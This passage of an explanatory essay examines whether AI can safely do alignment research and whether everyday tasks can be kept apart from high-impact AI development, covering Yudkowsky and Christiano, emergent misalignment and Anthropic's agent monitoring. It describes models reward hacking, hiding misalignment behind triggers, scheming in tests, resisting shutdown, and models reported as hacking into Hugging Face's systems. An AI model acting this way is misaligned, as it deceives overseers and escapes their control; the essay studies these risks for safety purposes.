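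Some evidence from work that people can check is encouraging. For example, the training methods of Chen's agents also worked on larger models. But Kenton and colleagues found that skill doesn't always carry over fully, even to new problems of the same kind. When they rewarded a model directly for correct answers, it scored much higher on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when an AI judge gave the reward, and they don't know why.

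Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the harder cases with tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Researchers could train a model using only the non-experts' judgements, then have the experts grade the results. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research projects completed after the model's training data ends, because the answers are known but the model hasn't seen them.

### From experiments to arguments

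Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical alignment research first. The plan depends on using that research to study how to judge conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could insert deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and count how many a debate catches. They could ask models to forecast the future of simulated societies, then run the simulations and compare. They could also study how models' behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, and look inside the models for signs that they are trying to mislead. Developers would then apply the most successful methods to conceptual research that has no answer to check against. The bus company could similarly test its reviewers on old designs with known faults hidden in them before trusting them with a new one.

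This turns part of a hard question into many easier ones, but the easier questions might not be representative. Planted errors, for example, are ones that somebody has already thought of. As with bugs in code, a reviewer can usually confirm a gap that an AI system points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing. The plan also requires that the systems not be scheming, because a schemer could behave well in the experiments and badly afterwards.

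Carlsmith also has doubts about how far help for judges can go. He thinks untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however finely it was divided and however many debates they heard. But he argues that the first automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, so experts would be judging something closer to a colleague's work than to a superintelligence's.

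### When correct pieces give a wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. The first is that when a task is split up, some of the pieces will still be matters of judgement. One piece of a safety assessment, for example, might be to judge how much can be learned about a new model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the original task, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

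The second objection is that findings can each be accurate and still support a wrong conclusion when combined. Debate works best on a chain of logical steps, where one false step is enough to refute the conclusion. An estimate of risk combines many uncertain findings, which may share an assumption. Suppose three tests each suggest that a battery will last ten years, and all three use heat to speed up ageing. If heat doesn't reproduce the way this battery wears out, all three results are misleading. The reports can still be accurate, in which case a critic who checks them for false claims won't find any.

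A critic could instead challenge the assumption that the tests are independent, but the judge would then face another hard judgement about how strongly they are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring it on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would have less to check and fewer hidden connections to miss. But if the original studies share a mistake, a faithful summary will reproduce it.

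The battery company can add a test that ages cells without heat, or put a few packs into buses and watch them closely, but it still has to notice that heat is the shared assumption.

None of these methods shows how to divide a project into pieces. If the company divides its project into electrodes, electrolyte and casing, it may get an excellent large battery and never consider a small one with chargers at the bus stops. Bowkis and colleagues include deciding which lines of research to pursue among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and Kirgis's agents did it badly. People can make that decision themselves, as Drexler's account allows, but they then need to understand the results well enough to know when they have divided the project badly.

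## Whether everyday tasks can be separated from high-impact development

Because research is hard to divide into pieces that people can check, developers might prefer to use AI for everyday tasks now and put off high-impact development until they know how to do it safely. Suppose an AI company wants its models to order lunch for the staff and help design the next model. It could keep these two jobs apart in three ways.

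| What the company separates | How | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | It works out the instructions, limits and checks for lunch without first working them out for research | Training on one job changes how the model does the other |
| Systems | It uses a weak model for lunch and a strong one for research | One general model does both jobs well, so nobody maintains two |
| Permissions | It uses one model for both jobs but gives the lunch assistant only a calendar, a list of caterers and £200 | The model gets around the limits, or the job needs broad access |

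The company can specify a lunch order clearly without knowing how to specify research. A fairly weak model can order lunch and ask about the budget before it pays, and its mistakes usually cost little. If it spoils one order in fifty and each spoiled order costs £100, a thousand orders will lose the company about £2,000, and the company will learn what to fix from the first few complaints. Serving nuts to someone with an allergy would be far worse, but people can foresee that danger and require the assistant to ask about allergies.

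Designing the next model takes much more ability than everyday tasks do, and the people reviewing the design may not know what to ask. A mistake could also affect everything the next model does.

### A bounded task that needs enormous ability

A task can have a clear end and still be dangerous. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry this way, so the AI would have to invent the technology. Producing the strawberries rather than something else would show that people can direct a very capable system, and stopping afterward would show that the system accepts limits. The cauldron task was dangerous because the broom had a reason to keep going, but the strawberry task requires a dangerous level of ability even if the AI stops on time.

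In an online discussion of the example, one critic said a more sensible test would be for a simple robot to enter a random home and make coffee with whatever it finds there. The critic argued that this should be just as difficult if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks. A defender of the strawberry example replied that making coffee is much easier because the robot can be far less intelligent. People can also understand the task, watch the robot, check the result, and even steer the robot by remote control. Even people who take the strawberry problem very seriously may therefore accept that everyday tasks are a separate and easier problem.

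The same critic objected that "do nothing else" has no clear meaning, because the atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere. The defender suggested putting the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and ruling out large effects outside it.

Another participant thought the task might be harder than anything people need done. Around 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about people might refuse to stop after making a strawberry. The participant also doubted that training could produce a sophisticated mind that stops after one task, because the planning habits that led it to make the first strawberry would probably lead it to make another. If this guess about how learned goals work is right, giving a very capable system a bounded task does little to limit what it does.

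Some of the complexity may also be hidden in the instruction. A third participant argued that learning what the user wants could be easier than defining "no undesirable side effects". Yudkowsky replied that people can collect data on human preferences only while systems are weak enough to be safe, and that this data won't cover the stranger outcomes a powerful system could cause.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks safe systems are too weak

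In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky accepts that people can build harmless systems. But he argues that a harmless system, like a sponge, won't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI six months later. He expects five more groups to gain the ability to destroy the world with AI within two years of the first.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone has to use AI for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take. If people could do something that powerful without AI, they could do it today. The AI would therefore need a plan that people couldn't have made, and they couldn't foresee everything the plan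 would do. He thinks no plan is both powerful enough to work and simple enough for people to check first.

Training is another obstacle, because a system can't fail a thousand times at burning the world's GPUs without people noticing. Developers would have to train it on small, safer tasks, where it can fail a million times as it learns, and hope that both its skill and its good behaviour carry over. Yudkowsky expects skill to carry over further than good behaviour because, as Bensinger also argued, training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. He also doubts that developers can confine a skill to approved uses, since any system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones.

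He also does not expect a capable planner to accept correction easily, since it would have the same reason as the broom to avoid being switched off. He compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then requiring it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in training but would probably fail on unfamiliar problems.

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that completed a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

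Yudkowsky claims that work as safe as ordering lunch will not protect anyone from the dangerous systems that others build, not that ordering lunch is itself dangerous. His claim depends heavily on the premise that only one enormous act would be enough to protect people. If many smaller contributions can reduce the danger, weaker systems may be able to make them.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano rejects that premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI could lower the risk without any single contribution being decisive, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

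He also expects AI to become useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. It would first help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He expects the first impressive technological projects to come from systems trained on small tasks with quick feedback. Those systems would then combine their skills in large projects, with many people involved at first. This resembles Drexler's collection of bounded services more than a single AI that goes straight from practice problems to nanotechnology.

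The two also disagree about how much people can learn in advance. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also argues that developers can keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, so good behaviour doesn't have to survive a sudden, huge increase in ability. Yudkowsky replies that some problems won't appear until systems are dangerous.

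Evidence since 2022 partly supports Christiano. Chen's automated researchers did useful alignment research without causing a catastrophe. But they had scores to improve, and Kirgis's agents did poorly without a score. Yudkowsky could also accept all of Chen's results without changing his position, because better training methods at one company don't prevent another from building something dangerous.

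Christiano's claim that checking work is much easier than producing it has had less support in practice. He based it on experience across research and development, where people usually produced the work. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even if each program is easier to check than to write, checking can take too long when AI writes thousands of them.

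The period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous could also be short. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for a review of LessWrong posts from 2022, attributes much of the remaining disagreement to how hard it is for developers to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Gradual progress towards that point doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop there. Christiano himself expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones.

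Christiano agrees that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and he counts this as a danger. If lunch assistants and coding agents work well enough to sell, their makers may feel little pressure to solve the harder problem of alignment until it is too late.

### Mathematics without ambition

Participants in a forum debate used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to discuss how dangerous an AI has to be before it can do decisive work. One argued that it is more useful to ask how strongly the *first* AI that can solve the problem would pursue goals of its own than to imagine a very capable AI with its own goals working on it. The participant reasoned that such an AI would be dangerous whatever task it had, so imagining it at work on a hard problem reveals little about the problem.

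The participant pointed out that humans came to dominate the world without solving the Riemann hypothesis. Evolution shaped human intelligence for something closer to building civilisations than doing mathematics. An AI trained mainly for science might have the opposite strengths, making major discoveries while being poor at gaining power. The participant admitted that this imbalance would stop helping once even the systems' weaker skills were enough to take over.

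Another participant replied that humans may have left the problem unsolved because few of them cared about it. A fair test would be whether, in histories where solving it was humanity's main goal, humans solved it sooner than they achieved domination.

Others thought that hard tasks encourage dangerous methods whatever the subject. Someone who had to win at chess would get a strong chess program rather than spend years studying the game. Similarly, an AI system with enough freedom might seek money, computers or influence before starting on a mathematics problem. A chess program doesn't seek these things because its designers can describe every legal move and limit its search to those moves.

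One commenter tried to find the threshold by imagining an AI that has to start a billion-dollar company. A specialised program might do it by trading shares extremely well. But if the company has to sell a real product against established competitors, the AI probably needs to know how to outwit people, and it may then realise it could outwit its owners. The commenter added that the AI could still be too weak to succeed.

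In 2026 a model solved ten open mathematical problems for OpenAI and supplied formal proofs, so highly advanced mathematics evidently doesn't require an AI that can take over the world. This supports the participant who expected AI's strengths to be uneven. But AI has also developed riskier skills. Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup.

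Developers might try to build a system that is superhuman in one field and no better than people in others. In one version, the system would think only about a small volume of space, such as five cubic feet, and build a machine there. A critic objected that an AI building nanotechnology in a small cube while ignoring everything outside might give off as much heat as a nuclear weapon. The proposal's defender said this would be a serious danger mainly with an extremely intelligent system, and suggested using a weaker one in Antarctica and watching for harmful waste. But the defender knew of no research that would let developers control what a system thinks about, which is harder than controlling what it does.

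### One model for both jobs

Companies use the same models for small jobs and for research. Claude Opus 4.8 ran Chen's automated alignment researchers, and Cursor tested it on software repairs. The reasons are technical as well as commercial, because the broad training that lets a model fill in the gaps in a request for lunch also teaches it about programming, security and persuasion. A smaller model could probably order lunch well enough, but it would still be a general-purpose model.

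When one model does both everyday tasks and high-impact development, training for one can change how it does the other. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether reward hacking has this effect. Models' scores on misalignment tests clearly rose once they began to hack, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. The timing suggests that learning to hack caused the change, though a correlation can't prove it.

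If the same thing happens in commercial models, the two specifications are no longer independent. Suppose the AI company trains its model on bug fixes with tests that are easy to cheat. The direct harm is some bad bug fixes, which engineers can find and repair. But the model might also become less honest when it reports on research or tells an employee what it ordered for lunch. Training on a bounded task would then be high-stakes even though mistakes in the task itself do little harm. Checkable coding tasks are an obvious place for this to start, because developers train on them heavily and models have found many ways to game them.

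One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts present reward hacking as acceptable. A prompt might tell the model that exploiting the tests is fine in this exercise. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The remedy limits the spread of bad behaviour but does not fix the flawed tests.

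The researchers also tried training a model on artificial documents to teach it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model seemed to accept this, as it expressed the belief far more often than the original model, even under hostile prompts and in debate, and described its own hacks more favourably. But the training didn't protect it from emergent misalignment as the prompts had. A model's statements about hacking may therefore reveal little about how learning to hack will change it.

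*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can appear to fix emergent misalignment while hiding it behind triggers in the context. For example, a model might pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a request resembles the tasks on which it learned to cheat. Thorough testing of the AI company's lunch assistant could therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves in the laboratory.

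### Separating permissions

The company can still limit what the model can reach in each job, whatever the model has learned. If the lunch assistant has access only to a calendar and £200, a change in its character can't do much damage unless the assistant gets around those limits. Limiting access is probably the most practical form of separation for everyday tasks. The Hugging Face case shows that models can reach systems outside the company, so the limits need testing against a model that is trying to get past them.

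Restricting an agent's permissions helps much less with research than with everyday tasks. An agent that helps design a company's next model may need to change the model's training code, and a harmful change there could affect everyone who later uses the model. The company can't remove access to that code without preventing the agent from doing its work.

However, it can review what the agent does. In *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Mint describes how Anthropic monitors its agents. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026, it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the most serious cases.

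People therefore see roughly one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and software does the rest of the checking. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed or how many of the blocked actions were harmless. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors block too little.

### How much development companies already delegate

AI companies are delegating work to AI without waiting for a way to separate everyday tasks from high-impact development. Anthropic measures this delegation with a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

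Mint reports that Anthropic found Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

These figures come from Anthropic's records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The rapid rise may also partly reflect how the scale works. If a task counted as AI-led once the AI did 70% of it, and the AI's share of every task rose from 65% to 75%, the proportion of AI-led tasks would jump from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's categories don't use an exact percentage, but any measure with a threshold can exaggerate a gradual change in this way.

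The index also doesn't show how much faster the research is going or how important the AI-led tasks were. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could help check such measures.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live, in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and announced the result.

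eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the arrangement as people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on bounded pieces. It adds that OpenAI's main figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, and not how many researchers they could replace.

Bounded tasks are hard to separate from AI development because the intern's tasks in OpenAI's definition are bounded, each with a clear description and taking a few days at most. Much of the work of building more powerful AI seems to consist of such tasks, so a rule that limited AI to bounded tasks would still allow a great deal of AI development.

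### A gradient, and how small tasks add up

The evidence looks more like a gradient than a sharp line. Participants in the forum debate could name tasks that seemed safe and tasks that seemed dangerous, but nobody could explain why the threshold should sit at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Anthropic's scale also divides a continuous range into levels. A sudden change is still possible later, since a system might gain a few skills that together let it escape control. But a gradient does make difficulty a poor basis for deciding which tasks are safe. Proving a hard theorem may need little contact with the world, while an easy change to a company's passwords could give an agent access to everything.

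Small tasks can also have large effects together. Suppose a million offices use the same lunch assistant, each ordering once a week. The assistant slightly favours one chain of caterers because its menus are easier to read, and this raises the chain's share of orders from 10% to 15%. No office would notice, and every lunch might be good, but the chain would gain 50,000 orders a week and its competitors might close. Limiting each assistant's spending to £200 wouldn't prevent this. Somebody would have to look at all the orders together. Anthropic designed its second monitoring system partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across many agents. This is the right kind of check, but nothing published so far shows how well it works.

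Small tasks can also build on one another. One agent fixes a bug in the code that trains a model, another speeds up a test, and a third prepares some data. An engineer could check each job, and none would be dangerous alone, but together they help produce a more capable model, which does the next set of jobs faster. Whether this also makes AI safer depends partly on what the company asks its agents to work on. Mint reported that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety. The share was about 12% for the part of that work that AI drove. Whether AI speeds up alignment research, as Christiano hopes, depends on such choices as well as on what the systems can do.

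Delegating work to AI also puts pressure on the people who check it. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project's time and human review takes 40%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.2 times faster, because it still takes 46% of the original time (6% for writing and 40% for review). Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. Anthropic has encountered this effect, known as Amdahl's law, in its own work. A company can then gain much more speed only by shortening the review, and a competitor that does so will move ahead. The separation between small tasks and high-impact development could therefore disappear without anyone deciding to end it, as reviewers approve more small changes with less time to consider their combined effect.
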